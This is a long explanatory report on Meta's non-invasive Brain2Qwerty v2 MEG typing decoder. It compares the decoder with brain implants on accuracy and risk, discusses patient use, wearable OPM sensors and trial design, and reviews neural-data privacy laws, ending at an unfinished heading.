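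Neuralink participants have also typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a digital keyboard. This method is the company's closest equivalent to Brain2Qwerty, and its top speed is nearly twice that of the BrainGate typing implant. But speed means little without an error rate, because people can type faster if they accept more mistakes.

On October 28, 2026, Neuralink announced the first results from VOICE, its speech trial. A participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a word error rate of 5.8% and a 125,000-word vocabulary. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company plans to enroll about six people who can no longer communicate because of ALS, a spinal cord injury or a stroke.

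These are strong results for a first week, but they come from one person, and Neuralink has not yet published a full paper. 江流川 points out that 75 words a minute could be an average or a maximum, and that the company has not said whether the sentences were set in advance. T15 was slower, but his results are better documented. His system got 3.5% of words wrong when he silently copied sentences at 50 words a minute, and it has worked for much longer.

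Paradromics announced in September 2026 that a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease was communicating live through its fully implanted device. She chose her own words and spoke with her grandchildren on the phone. This is a more natural test than copying sentences, but a successful phone call can't be compared with a word error rate.

### What are the risks, and how long do implants last?

The typing and speech implants from BrainGate require surgeons to open the skull and push electrodes into the cortex. The operation can cause bleeding, infection and seizures. Cables connect the electrodes to sockets that pass through the skin, which creates a lasting risk of infection.

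The most useful safety figures come from a 2023 interim report on the BrainGate trial (Rubin et al.). It covered 14 people and 12,203 days with implants, about 33 years in total. The researchers recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. The most common was skin irritation around the socket. There were no infections inside the skull, no deaths or permanent increases in disability due to the device, and no safety problems that required its removal.

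That is about one serious event for every five and a half years of use. The record is reassuring for an experimental operation, but 14 people are too few to measure rare complications. If a complication affected one patient in 20, a group this size would have about a 49% chance of having no cases. Other studies add only a little more experience. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a scoping review, found 15 studies of implants inside the cortex, covering 29 cases in total, and some people may have taken part in more than one study.

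Neuralink has reported no serious adverse events among its first 21 participants, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. That safety record doesn't show that the implants work reliably, because electrodes can stop providing useful signals without injuring anyone. Musk said that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working in the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. In the second recipient, 39% were working, according to the headline of Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

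The BrainGate report gives an average device lifetime of 872 days per person, about 2.4 years, but this includes people who were still using their implants. In participant T15, more than 90% of the electrodes in each array could still detect spikes after 19 months, and videos show him using the system 874 days after surgery. These results don't show how many implants will work for ten years, which matters a great deal to a young person with a spinal injury. Replacing a failed device could mean another brain operation.

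MEG avoids these surgical risks. However, T15 used his implant at home for up to 19 hours at a time after his carers spent 20 minutes setting it up, while version 2 needs a scanner that fills a room. The implant system wasn't fully portable either, since its computers sat on a large cart and he could not take it outside the house.

### The systems side by side

The table uses copying tests for the error rates where possible, because they come closest to Meta's experiment.

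| | Brain2Qwerty v2 | BrainGate typing implant | T15's speech implant | Neuralink VOICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | 9 healthy volunteers | 2 people with paralysis | 1 man with ALS | 1 person with ALS so far |
| **Signal** | Magnetic fields outside the head | Spikes and nearby activity, 384 electrodes | Spikes and nearby activity, 256 electrodes | Electrical activity, threads in the brain |
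| **What the user does** | Types | Attempts to type | Attempts to speak | Attempts to speak |
| **Training** | 10 hours per person | As few as 30 sentences | Up to 20 sentences a day, plus all earlier recordings | Result from first week of use |
| **Words per minute** | Set by the volunteer's typing | Up to 22 and about 9 | 31 aloud, 50 silently | 75 |
| **Word error rate** | 39% average, 22% best | 1.6% for the faster typist | Under 1% aloud, 3.5% silently | 5.8% |
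| **Live use** | Not demonstrated | Yes, at home | Yes, over 3,800 hours at home | Yes |
| **Main risk** | No surgery | Brain surgery, sockets through the skin | Brain surgery, sockets through the skin | Brain surgery |

The training row is the hardest to compare. Recording thirty sentences takes minutes, but a decoder may also use recordings from earlier days. T15's network learned from everything he had copied or confirmed as correct, which by the end covered well over a year of use. A new implant user would not have that much data. Still, an implant can become useful quickly, and its decoder can keep learning while the person communicates. Meta's volunteers spent ten hours in a scanner and got no practical benefit from the system during that time.

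Meta's average covers nine people, including those for whom the system worked badly. The implant figures come from one or two people, so the next patient could do much worse. But the gap between error rates of 39% and a few percent is too large for the difference in sample size to explain, especially as several implants in different people now have low error rates.

### Was this accuracy "exclusive to surgical implants"?

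In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that decoding without surgery "starts to operate at a level of accuracy previously thought exclusive to surgical implants." Several implant studies did report word error rates in or near version 2's range of 22 to 39%:

| Study | What the person did | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 2021 | Attempted speech | 50 words | 26% (median) |
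| Stanford, 2023 | Attempted speech | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| UCSF, 2023 | Attempted speech | 1,024 words | 25% (median) |
| Stanford, 2025 | Imagined speech | 125,000 words | 26–54% |

The 2021 result was a landmark because it decoded full words from someone who could not speak. Its vocabulary was only 50 words, whereas version 2 can produce any English word. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* notes that implant researchers have reused those 50 words many times.

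The Stanford result from 2023 is a better match because its vocabulary covers nearly everything people say. Version 2's best volunteer had a slightly lower error rate, 22% against Stanford's 23.8%. That supports Meta's claim, since the Stanford result was among the best in the world only three years earlier. However, the average volunteer did not reach this level, and comparing the best of nine people with a single implant user favors Meta.

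The claim is weaker if one compares version 2 with implants that also decode hand movements. In 2021, five years before version 2, the handwriting implant decoded text live from a man who could not move his hand, and got about 6% of characters wrong without autocorrection. Version 2's encoder gets 28% wrong without a separate language model, nearly five times as many.

Meta's wording is defensible if "a level of accuracy" means the accuracy of the leading speech implants in 2023 and applies only to the best volunteer. MEG has not caught up with implants, and the abstract describes methods without surgery as "still lagging behind." With a 125,000-word vocabulary, implants' error rate for attempted speech fell from 23.8% in 2023 to 2.5% in 2024 and below 1% in 2026. Card and colleagues attribute the stability of their latest system partly to a more powerful decoder that keeps adapting during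 use, an approach Meta could also try.

The error rates probably understate the implants' advantage for patients, because the implant results come from people with paralysis and version 2's come only from healthy volunteers.

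## What would have to change before it could help a patient who cannot speak?

Brain2Qwerty v2 was trained on brain recordings from people who can type. A patient who cannot speak but can still type doesn't need it, because a phone can read their typed words aloud. To be useful, the system would have to work for people who can no longer move their hands, and work better than whatever they use now.

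### What do patients use now?

Many people who can't use their hands can still control their eyes. An eye tracker uses a camera to follow their gaze across an on-screen keyboard, and usually types a key once they have looked at it for a set time. Scientific American calls this method slow, and the wait is the main reason. If each key takes 0.4 seconds to find and 0.8 seconds of steady gaze, a person types 50 characters a minute, or about ten words. Word prediction can raise the speed, and so can a shorter wait, though a shorter wait causes more accidental keystrokes.

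Someone with a single reliable movement, such as a twitch of a finger or cheek, can type by pressing a switch. Software highlights the rows of a letter grid one at a time until the person presses the switch, then highlights the letters in that row the same way. With five rows of six letters and one second per step, choosing a letter takes 6.5 seconds on average, or about two words a minute without word prediction.

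Some people with locked-in syndrome can still blink or move their eyes up and down, which is enough for basic signals (Alba Diaz, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal sensor set for MEG-based spontaneous and intended speech decoding*). People who are completely locked in have no reliable movement, so they can communicate only through a device that reads brain activity directly.

Such devices already exist in the form of EEG spellers. The user typically watches a screen of flickering letters, and the brain's response shows which letter they are attending to. *MEG Sensor Selection for Neural Speech Decoding* reports that commercial spellers produce under ten words a minute and can be tiring to use. Even that speed may be hard to reach in practice. *Optimising non-invasive brain-computer interface systems for free communication between naïve human participants* (Renton, Mattingley and Painter,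 2019) notes that the best results, about ten words a minute, typically came from experienced users typing the same phrase repeatedly. These spellers also depend on vision, so they suit few people who can't direct their eyes.

| What the person can still do | Current aid | Possible benefit from typing with MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Move their hands | Keyboard with a synthetic voice | None |
| Control their eyes but not their hands | Eye tracker | Faster writing, if errors are rare enough |
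| Make one small movement | Switch | Much faster writing, with the switch to approve each sentence |
| Make no reliable movement | EEG speller, with difficulty | Uncertain |

The people in the third row may gain the most, because their current aids are slow. The Next Web also concludes that people with limited mobility might benefit but fully locked-in people are unlikely to.

A completely locked-in person could not confirm by speaking or moving that a decoded sentence was right, but might be able to do so with a simpler brain signal. In *Target of selective auditory attention can be robustly followed with MEG* (2023), fifteen healthy volunteers heard one voice repeating "yes" and another repeating "no" from different directions, and attended to one of them. The researchers could reliably tell which one from a single second of MEG. The task requires neither movement nor sight. It would be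 a slow way to write, but it could let a patient accept or reject a decoded sentence.

### How could someone train it without typing?

When a patient cannot type, the usual approach is to give them a sentence, ask them to try to type it, and train the software with that sentence as the correct answer. Version 2 suits this better than version 1 because its encoder learns from the text alone. The typing implant in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* also relies on attempted finger movements.

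When a paralyzed person tries to move a finger, they send the command even though the finger doesn't move, whereas imagining the movement means rehearsing it while holding the command back. Attempts are closer to what many patients would do, but studies of healthy people usually have to test imagination because a healthy volunteer can't attempt to type without actually typing.

Both are harder to check than real typing. *Decoding Imagined and Spoken Phrases From Non-invasive Neural (MEG) Signals* (2020) notes that a recording proves what someone said aloud, whereas whether they imagined a phrase as instructed is "ambiguous, indefinite, and subjective." If a patient loses their place halfway through a sentence, the rest of that training example will be wrong without anyone knowing. Highlighting each letter in turn would keep the patient on track, but the brain would also respond to the highlighting,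 and the decoder might learn that response instead of the attempted movement. It would then fail when the patient wrote without prompts.

MEG has detected attempted hand movements in paralyzed people. In *Real-Time Control of a Neuroprosthetic Hand by Magnetoencephalographic Signals from Paralysed Patients* (2016), severely paralyzed patients and an amputee operated a prosthetic hand live by trying to move their own affected hand. The slow part of the MEG signal was enough to infer when they were trying to move and which type of movement they meant. Version 1 of Brain2Qwerty also used only the slower part of the signal. Still, telling a few hand movements apart is far easier than telling apart 26 letters, several of which are typed with the same finger.

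Research on speech gives an idea of how much weaker the signal is without movement. Dash, Ferrari and Wang (2024), in *Neural Decoding of Spontaneous Overt and Intended Speech*, used MEG to record seven healthy people who said "yes" or "no" whenever they chose. A neural network identified the word 90.4% of the time from recordings made while they spoke, and 67.2% of the time from recordings made just before they spoke. Guessing would give 50%.

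The drop is larger than it looks. If both words are equally common and equally hard to decode, the information in each answer is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the accuracy. This gives 0.54 bits for spoken words and 0.09 bits for intended ones, about a sixth as much. A system with 67.2% accuracy would need about 21 repetitions of the same answer to get it right 95% of the time by majority vote, assuming independent errors. At the volunteers' pace of one word every four or five seconds, a single yes or no would take about a minute and a half.

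These were healthy people about to speak, so the result may not apply to a paralyzed person's attempts, which last longer and involve the full command to move. Still, it suggests that version 2's 39% word error rate would rise a good deal without real movement.

EEG does worse at imagined movement. Lévy and colleagues cite a public benchmark in which accuracy was only 43.3% on an imagined-movement task with four options, where chance is 25%.

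Researchers could also train the encoder on healthy volunteers' real typing, then adapt it to a patient's attempts to type. Lévy and colleagues list this kind of generalization as one possible way to help locked-in patients, along with an imagined version of the task. The EEG study *From pronounced to imagined* (2025) similarly used recordings of words people said aloud to help decode words they imagined.

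People with a degenerative disease such as ALS could instead have their brain activity recorded while they can still type, much as some now record their voice for a synthetic copy. Lévy and colleagues think their setup may suit such patients while they retain some movement. The keystrokes would provide correct labels for the recordings, but the decoder would have to keep working as the disease progressed, and no one has tested that with Brain2Qwerty.

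### Would an injured brain give the same signals?

That probably depends on where the injury is. A stroke in the brainstem can cut the connection between the brain and the muscles while leaving the motor cortex intact. But ALS kills nerve cells in the motor cortex, and a stroke there can destroy the area version 2 mainly relies on.

Decoding accuracy varies widely among paralyzed patients and falls as their loss of movement becomes more severe, according to *Closed-Loop Control of a Neuroprosthetic Hand by Magnetoencephalographic Signals*. Smithsonian magazine's *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts* reports that one of two people with typing implants typed much faster than the other, perhaps partly because they had different conditions.

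In *Automatic detection of ALS from single-trial MEG signals during speech tasks*, Dash, Teplansky and colleagues (2024) proposed diagnosing ALS from changes in cortical activity, reasoning that these changes are large enough for software to tell patients from healthy people. If so, a decoder trained only on healthy people would receive signals from a patient with ALS that differ from its training data.

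Paralyzed people also can't press keys, so they don't feel a key under the finger. A decoder trained on healthy typists could have learned to depend on the brain's response to that touch.

Medical equipment can also interfere with the recording. Metal did so for one healthy volunteer in version 1, and many patients have a ventilator, a pump or an implanted stimulator. Qin, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *The dual future of OPM-MEG* that interference from such hardware is often unavoidable in patients, so the recording and analysis methods have to cope with it.

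MEG might help some patients even if it never becomes good enough for daily writing. Both studies of the prosthetic hand suggest using MEG to estimate how well a paralyzed person could control an implant. A short scan could then spare someone an operation that was unlikely to work.

### Why can't patients take the scanner home?

A conventional MEG scanner and its shielded room generally cost millions of dollars, and the liquid helium that cools the sensors adds to the running costs. Qin and colleagues say these costs have limited MEG to a small number of sites worldwide.

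The fixed helmet is a particular difficulty for patients. When the head moves, each sensor records a different part of the brain from a different distance. Healthy volunteers can sit still for an hour, but people with spasms or poor head control often can't, and some can't sit upright in the scanner at all.

Version 2's developers see portable sensors that work at room temperature as the way forward, according to The Decoder. They mean optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs), which are small, need no helium and can be mounted in a light helmet. The company Cerca Magnetics already makes wearable scanners that use them.

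#### How does an OPM work?

The core of a typical OPM is a tiny glass cell of rubidium vapor heated to about 150°C. Each rubidium atom behaves like a very small magnet. A laser shines through the vapor and aligns the atoms, which then absorb little of its light. A magnetic field turns them out of alignment, so they absorb more. A detector on the far side measures the drop in brightness, which shows how strong the field is.

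The cell is hot, but a thin layer of insulation protects the skin, so the sensor can sit within millimeters of the scalp. Alba Diaz and colleagues report that the signal there is about four times as strong as in a conventional scanner. But an OPM's own noise is 2.5 to 5 times that of a cooled sensor, based on the figures in Qin and colleagues, so the stronger signal and the higher noise roughly cancel. The more important gain may be sharpness, because the fields from neighboring patches of cortex overlap less close to the scalp. That could help a decoder tell one finger from another.

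OPMs also move with the head, so each one stays over the same part of the brain. Qin and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people nodded, stretched, drank and played a ball game while wearing the sensors.

#### Why do OPMs still need shielding?

The most sensitive OPMs work only where there is almost no other magnetic field. Their atoms constantly collide, and in anything but a very weak field those collisions disturb the atoms' alignment. The Earth's field is about 50,000 nanotesla, while these sensors can typically tolerate only a few.

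Even a well-shielded room leaves a small field, and it becomes a problem when the wearer moves. Suppose 5 nanotesla remain. Turning a sensor by one degree can change its reading by

5 × sin 1° ≈ 0.09 nanotesla

which is almost 90 times a strong brain signal of 0.001 nanotesla. Laboratories therefore surround the person with electric coils that cancel the remaining field and adjust as the head moves, and then remove more of the interference with software. The result is a wearable helmet inside a room full of equipment. A patient could wear it in bed or in a wheelchair, but only in that room.

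The shielding can be lighter than for a conventional scanner. *Neuromagnetism “On the Cheap”* (2026) uses movement-related signals to test a system with a cylindrical shield and sensors over only part of the head. This design suits a typing decoder because most of the useful signal comes from the motor cortex.

Diamond-based sensors may eventually work without shielding. Alba Diaz and colleagues describe a recent one that operates at room temperature, but its noise is about 9.4 picotesla, nearly a thousand times the 0.01 that OPMs reach on the same measure. Averaging repeated recordings reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so matching OPMs this way would take almost a million repetitions.

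### How many sensors does it need?

A wearable device would be cheaper and lighter with fewer sensors, so Meta's team tested version 2 with only some of them. The Decoder reports that half the sensors gave nearly the full performance. If the scanner had 306 channels, as in version 1, half would be about 150. One wearable system that Alba Diaz and colleagues mention has 45 or 46 OPMs, so the test doesn't yet show that a system that small would work well enough.

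The test also used cooled sensors. Because these are far from the brain, neighboring ones record much the same mixture of signals, and removing every second one loses little information. Each OPM picks up signals from a smaller area, so gaps between them could matter more. But a designer could put nearly all of them over the motor cortex.

Alba Diaz and colleagues reduced the number of sensors much further, using the yes-or-no recordings from Dash and colleagues. Their software started with no sensors and kept adding whichever one improved accuracy most, until no further sensor helped. The selected sensors, seven or eight on average and never more than 23, did about as well as the full set of 203.

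That number is probably too low for typing, because distinguishing two words takes much less information than distinguishing all the keys on a keyboard. The comparison also favored small sets, because the classifiers had roughly 110 training examples per person and the full set gave them 1,421 measurements per example, so they could easily fit chance patterns. With about 48 test examples per person, individual accuracies were also uncertain by several percentage points.

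The same study found that speech decoding sometimes worked best with signals between 62 and 125 cycles a second. Recording these takes at least 250 readings a second. Version 1 decoded typing from 50 readings a second, so a wearable device for typing could use slower electronics.

### What have researchers decoded with OPMs?

The most impressive result so far is the live spelling system in *Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers* (2021), which had an average accuracy of 97.7%. Users chose letters through their brain's response to visual stimulation, as with an EEG speller. The result shows that optically pumped magnetometers (OPMs) can support a live interface, but not that they can pick out finger movements.

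Two newer studies examined movement. *Detecting Event-Related Spectral Perturbations in Right-Handed Sensorimotor Cortical Responses Using OPM-MEG* (2025) measured brain activity while right-handed people tapped their fingers, and found a clear difference between the two hands. *Decoding Motor States from Phase–Amplitude Coupling Measured by OPM-MEG* (June 2026) compared rest, imagined movement and real movement. Its classifier, which was based on how the strength of fast brain rhythms varied in step with slower ones, reached a balanced accuracy of 85.9%, where chance was 50%.

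That is encouraging for patients, because it suggests that OPMs can detect imagined movement. But none of these studies decoded individual keys, and detecting that someone is imagining a movement doesn't reveal which finger they are imagining moving.

Alba Diaz and colleagues also cite a promising experiment in which 24 OPMs identified single brain responses to tones more accurately than conventional sensors did. But Qin and colleagues describe OPM interfaces as proofs of concept that are not yet ready for routine use. The obvious next experiment for Meta's team is to have the same volunteers type in both a conventional scanner and an OPM helmet. The existing recordings might help train a decoder for the helmet, although the sensors' different positions would make this harder.

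### What trial would show that it helps?

A convincing trial would enroll people who can't speak or type and have them write their own sentences in real time. It would compare the system with each person's current communication aid, because eye trackers are already available, work at home and need only a few minutes of calibration.

Accuracy and speed have to count together, since a fast system loses its advantage if the user must keep correcting it. The time per finished word is roughly

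t = 60 / r + e × c

where r is the speed in words per minute before correction, e is the word error rate, and c is the number of seconds needed to correct a word. Suppose a patient could attempt to type at 22 words a minute, the top speed with the typing implant, and corrected errors with an eye tracker. At ten words a minute, retyping a word with the eyes takes six seconds, and selecting it might take two more, so c is 8.

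| Method | Word error rate | Finished words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracker alone | Ignored | 10 |
| MEG, version 2's average | 39% | 10.3 |
| MEG, version 2's best volunteer | 22% | 13.4 |
| MEG, hypothetical improvement | 10% | 17.0 |

With these assumptions, the average version 2 user would gain almost nothing over an eye tracker, even if the system worked as well for patients as for healthy volunteers. At about nine words a minute, the speed of the slower implant user, MEG would be slower than the eye tracker even if it made no errors. Someone who relies on a switch at two words a minute could benefit much more, but would also need a quicker way to correct mistakes than retyping words with the switch.

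The comparison should also include calibration time. At 13.4 words a minute instead of ten, a user saves about 1.5 seconds a word, so it would take about 24,000 words to make up for ten hours of calibration. That is a modest amount of writing for a regular user, but the calibration would have to last that long. If a patient had to spend an hour recalibrating before every session, most of the benefit would disappear.

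The trial should also count how often the system produces a sentence while the patient is resting. It should last for weeks, because fatigue and changes in the signal may not appear in one session.

Meta presents version 2 as research that could help people with brain lesions, but its announcement mentions no patient trial. A first study could use an existing scanner instead of waiting for OPMs. A few people who have lost hand movement but can still speak, such as some with spinal cord injuries, could try to type given sentences. They could tell the researchers when they had lost their place or made a mistake, which would solve much of the labeling problem. If version 2 couldn't decode their attempts, a better helmet would be unlikely to make it work for people who can't speak.

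## Who may use brain recordings, and which laws protect them?

Brain2Qwerty v2 has not yet helped a patient, but the brain recordings used to develop it already exist. Meta, which leads the research, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Advertisers pay for predictions of what people want, so it is reasonable to ask why Meta is learning to decode brain signals.

The strongest form of the worry is about what future decoders could find in recordings made today. A recording can last indefinitely, while decoders keep improving. Someone who lets a company record their brain activity to decode their typing may also be giving it whatever a future model can find in the same file, such as signs of attention, tiredness or illness. Castillo Parrilla, Ramón Fernández and Sanz de Galdeano Arocena (2026), in *Guía para el uso de neurodatos*, a Spanish legal guide to neural data, point out that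 brain signals can reveal things a person isn't yet conscious of. This makes it hard to give informed consent, because people may not know what they are sharing.

### What has Meta tried before?

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced in 2017 that it wanted to build a wearable device for typing directly from the brain. It aimed for 100 words a minute and wanted to use the technology in augmented-reality glasses that people would wear all day (Abril, 2019, *Facebook Is Working on Sci-Fi Tech That Would Let Users Type*). It funded research at UCSF with volunteers who already had electrodes on their brains for epilepsy treatment, and said it had no contact with them. Mark Chevillet, who directed the research at Facebook, expected a wearable product to take at least another ten years and said, "We don't have the ability to answer all the ethical questions."

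In July 2021, Facebook stopped developing the headset and focused on wrist-worn devices instead. It had bought the start-up CTRL-labs in 2019 for a wristband that detects the electrical activity of muscles, a method called electromyography (EMG). Since September 2025, Meta has sold an EMG wristband, the Neural Band, with its Ray-Ban Display glasses. In a *Nature* paper that year, its researchers reported that people wearing a research version could write about 21 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. The decoder worked for people whose data it had not been trained on, which no one has yet shown for Brain2Qwerty.

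This history partly supports the worry, because the 2017 project aimed at a consumer product and Meta did eventually sell one that reads the body's electrical signals. However, Jean-Rémi King, who leads the Brain2Qwerty research, said in 2025 that "our effort is not at all toward products," as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Meta develops 'hat' for typing text by thinking*. His reason was that a product would be too difficult. His statement is therefore good evidence of Meta's plans at the time, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if a cheap wearable scanner became available.

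King also described a different motive, to learn how the brain handles language and use those principles to improve AI. That could be valuable to Meta even if no consumer ever wears a scanner.

The present system is of almost no use for advertising, since Meta's apps already receive the text people type into them. Releasing the code lets outsiders scrutinize the method, but it also lets other companies and governments build on it, and it does not limit what Meta does with recordings it holds.

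### What did the volunteers agree to?

Lévy and colleagues report that the 35 volunteers for version 1 gave informed consent and received 12 euros an hour, and that a local ethics committee approved the study. Their paper doesn't include the consent form, which would show whether the volunteers agreed to uses beyond research on language and communication.

A recruitment notice may show some of what the version 2 volunteers were told. Parke's *How does the brain process language during writing?* describes a BCBL study in which native English speakers listen to sentences and type them during ten MEG sessions. The notice doesn't mention Brain2Qwerty, but the task and number of sessions match, it lists Meta as a collaborator, and the contact shares a surname and initial with a version 2 author. If this is the same study, the nine volunteers were native English speakers recorded in San Sebastián.

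The notice says the main aim is to understand how the brain produces language, and that the results may contribute to assistive technology and brain-computer interfaces. It offers 6 euros for a typing test, 12 euros an hour for the sessions and a 200-euro bonus for finishing. If each session took an hour, the total would be 326 euros, and the bonus would make up over 60% of it. Researchers often use such bonuses because an incomplete set of recordings is less useful. Ethics committees examine them because volunteers are supposed to be free to leave at any time, and those who leave early would lose a large final payment.

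Leaving the study also has less effect once the data is public. BCBL could delete a volunteer's version 1 recordings from its own computers and from Hugging Face, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded them. Hugging Face's page for *DECOMEG* showed 1,516 downloads in one month. The dataset's noncommercial license binds people who download the data, but doesn't by itself restrict whoever owns the rights to it.

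### Can someone trace a recording to a person?

BCBL had good reason to leave the anatomical brain scans out of the public dataset, because software can reconstruct a person's face from such a scan. In a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Christopher Schwarz and colleagues used face-recognition software to match 84 volunteers' scans to their photographs, and correctly matched 83% of them.

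MEG recordings differ consistently enough to tell people apart, even though they don't show faces. Jason da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2021) did this with 158 people who rested in an MEG scanner, using recordings as short as 30 seconds. The method still worked with recordings made weeks later. But to identify the person in an anonymous recording this way, someone would need a second MEG recording labelled with that person's name. Few people have one, although a person who volunteers for one MEG study may well have taken part in others at the same laboratory.

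The keystroke logs may be a more practical way to identify the Brain2Qwerty volunteers, because many more organizations have records of how people type. Alejandro Acien and colleagues (2021) trained a network called TypeNet to recognize people from the timing of about 50 keystrokes on an ordinary keyboard. When they set it to make false matches and false rejections at equal rates, each rate was 2.2%. That is accurate enough to support a suspicion about one person, but a search through a million people would produce about 22,000 false matches. The Brain2Qwerty volunteers also used an unfamiliar keyboard and couldn't see their text, so they may not have typed with their usual rhythm.

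The dataset page also shows which subject numbers belong to the same volunteer and mentions one person's metallic implant. Researchers need both details to use the data correctly. Neither detail identifies anyone by itself, but a colleague or relative who knew that someone had volunteered might be able to recognize that person.

### Can it reveal health information?

Brain recordings can reveal medical conditions, at least in some cases. Hospitals use MEG to find where epileptic seizures begin, so a recording made for another purpose could show signs of epilepsy. Dash and colleagues have also worked on detecting ALS from MEG.

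Brain recordings can also gain new medical uses years after people agreed to make them. A public notice from the Center for Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience's *CRCNS* project in Madrid tells people who took part in studies between 2009 and 2015 about data sharing with a US-Spanish project. That project, which the center joined in 2021, looks for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in MEG recordings.

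The risk is smaller for the Brain2Qwerty volunteers than it would be for patients, because patients' recordings would be medical data from the start. The volunteers in the first study were healthy and mostly young, with an average age of 32.

### Which laws apply?

The volunteers' main protection is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because BCBL is in Spain and, according to Castillo Parrilla and colleagues, neither the EU nor Spain has a law specifically about neural data. The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person. It still covers recordings labeled with subject numbers instead of names if someone can reasonably link them to a person. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled that whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. The same file may be personal data for BCBL, which could have the list of names, but not for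 a stranger who downloads it.

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Castillo Parrilla and colleagues classify brain recordings as biometric data, but a decoder that predicts letters from them doesn't use them to identify anyone. Whether the recordings get the extra protection may therefore depend on whether they reveal other sensitive information, such as an illness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the extra protection also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly.

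The GDPR lets scientists reuse personal data for new studies more easily than companies can reuse it for marketing, provided the scientists use safeguards. Privately funded research qualifies, so Meta could probably rely on this exception for work like Brain2Qwerty. The exception would not allow Meta to transfer the recordings to its advertising business.

American state laws wouldn't protect volunteers who live in Spain, and they generally exempt research conducted under federal rules on human subjects. Their main targets are companies that collect neural data from consumers. The table shows how they compare with other measures:

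| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Research data | Consumer devices | Inferences from signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | In force | Yes, with some flexibility | Yes | Yes, if about an identifiable person |
| Colorado | In force since August 2024 | Mostly exempt | Yes, if the data is for identifying people | Yes, on topics such as health or religion |
| California | In force since January 2025 | Mostly exempt | Yes | Yes, if used to build a profile |
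| Montana | In force since October 2025 | Mostly exempt | Yes | Unclear |
| Connecticut | In force since July 2026 | Mostly exempt | Yes, for the brain and spinal cord only | Yes, if they reveal something sensitive, such as a health condition |
| MIND Act (US) | Proposed | Study only | Study only | Study only |
| Chile's constitution | In force since October 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted November 2025, not binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

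The four state laws differ most in how they would treat a product like Meta's wristband. Colorado and California cover measurements of the peripheral nervous system, which includes the nerves that control the hand. An EMG wristband detects muscle activity, but each pulse in a muscle fiber follows a pulse in the nerve that drives it, so there is a good argument that both laws apply. Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only the central nervous system, so it probably excludes the wristband's data. Montana excludes information about the "downstream physical effects" of nerve activity, including movement, and lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion covers EMG.

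Industry groups have lobbied mainly over these definitions. The New York Times reported in 2024 that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, had successfully pushed for Colorado's law to focus on data used to identify people. This leaves a large gap, because a company could use neural data to judge someone's mood without trying to identify them. TechNet also objected to including peripheral nerves in California's law, arguing that the law would then cover almost any technology that records human behavior.

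The rights also vary by state. Colorado and Connecticut require companies to get consent before they process neural data, and Montana requires express consent. California instead lets people tell a company to limit its use of their neural data, but only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics about them.

#### New rules in California

California has continued to legislate. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) describes companies, lawmakers and unions competing to influence the rules. According to the Russian news site APN, one bill, AB 1883, would as of August have banned employers from using AI monitoring tools to recognize or predict workers' emotions or to collect neural data. It had exceptions for safety and for some defense, aviation and space work, and fines of up to $500 per violation. Employers could still have inferred a worker's state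 from their behavior.

The bill appears to have become law in some form. The governor had until September 30 to act on the year's bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In November, *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Morrison & Foerster, described California as breaking new ground on neural data in workplace surveillance.

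California's governor vetoed a broader measure that would have banned companies from selling or sharing sensitive information such as location and biometric data. The governor called a "categorical ban" "a step too far," according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*. The ban would probably have covered neural data, which the state already counts as sensitive.

#### The federal government

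The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against companies that use neural data unfairly or deceptively. For example, the FTC could pursue a company that promised not to use brain signals for advertising and then did so. If the company made no such promise, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which is harder. The FTC's rule on reporting breaches of health data probably applies to neural data as well.

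Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced the MIND Act in September 2025. It would require the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules for it, but would not regulate companies directly. The study and recommendations would also cover related data, such as eye movements and heart rate, that can suggest a person's mental state. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

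#### Chile and UNESCO

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information derived from it. The first major test, in 2023, involved Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. He had bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. The free version of its software did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. The company argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymized data for research.

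Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete the data. It found that the company needed specific consent to use a customer's brain data for research, even in anonymized form. Volunteers in a study like Brain2Qwerty are in a different position because they know they are taking part in research. But the ruling would matter if Meta wanted to train a decoder on recordings from customers in Chile.

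UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology is the broadest of these measures but the weakest legally, because the governments that agreed to it don't have to turn it into law. It calls for explicit consent, warns against monitoring workers' productivity through brain signals, and advises against nonmedical use in children. It also covers other data that can reveal mental states.

### Does the brain need rights of its own?

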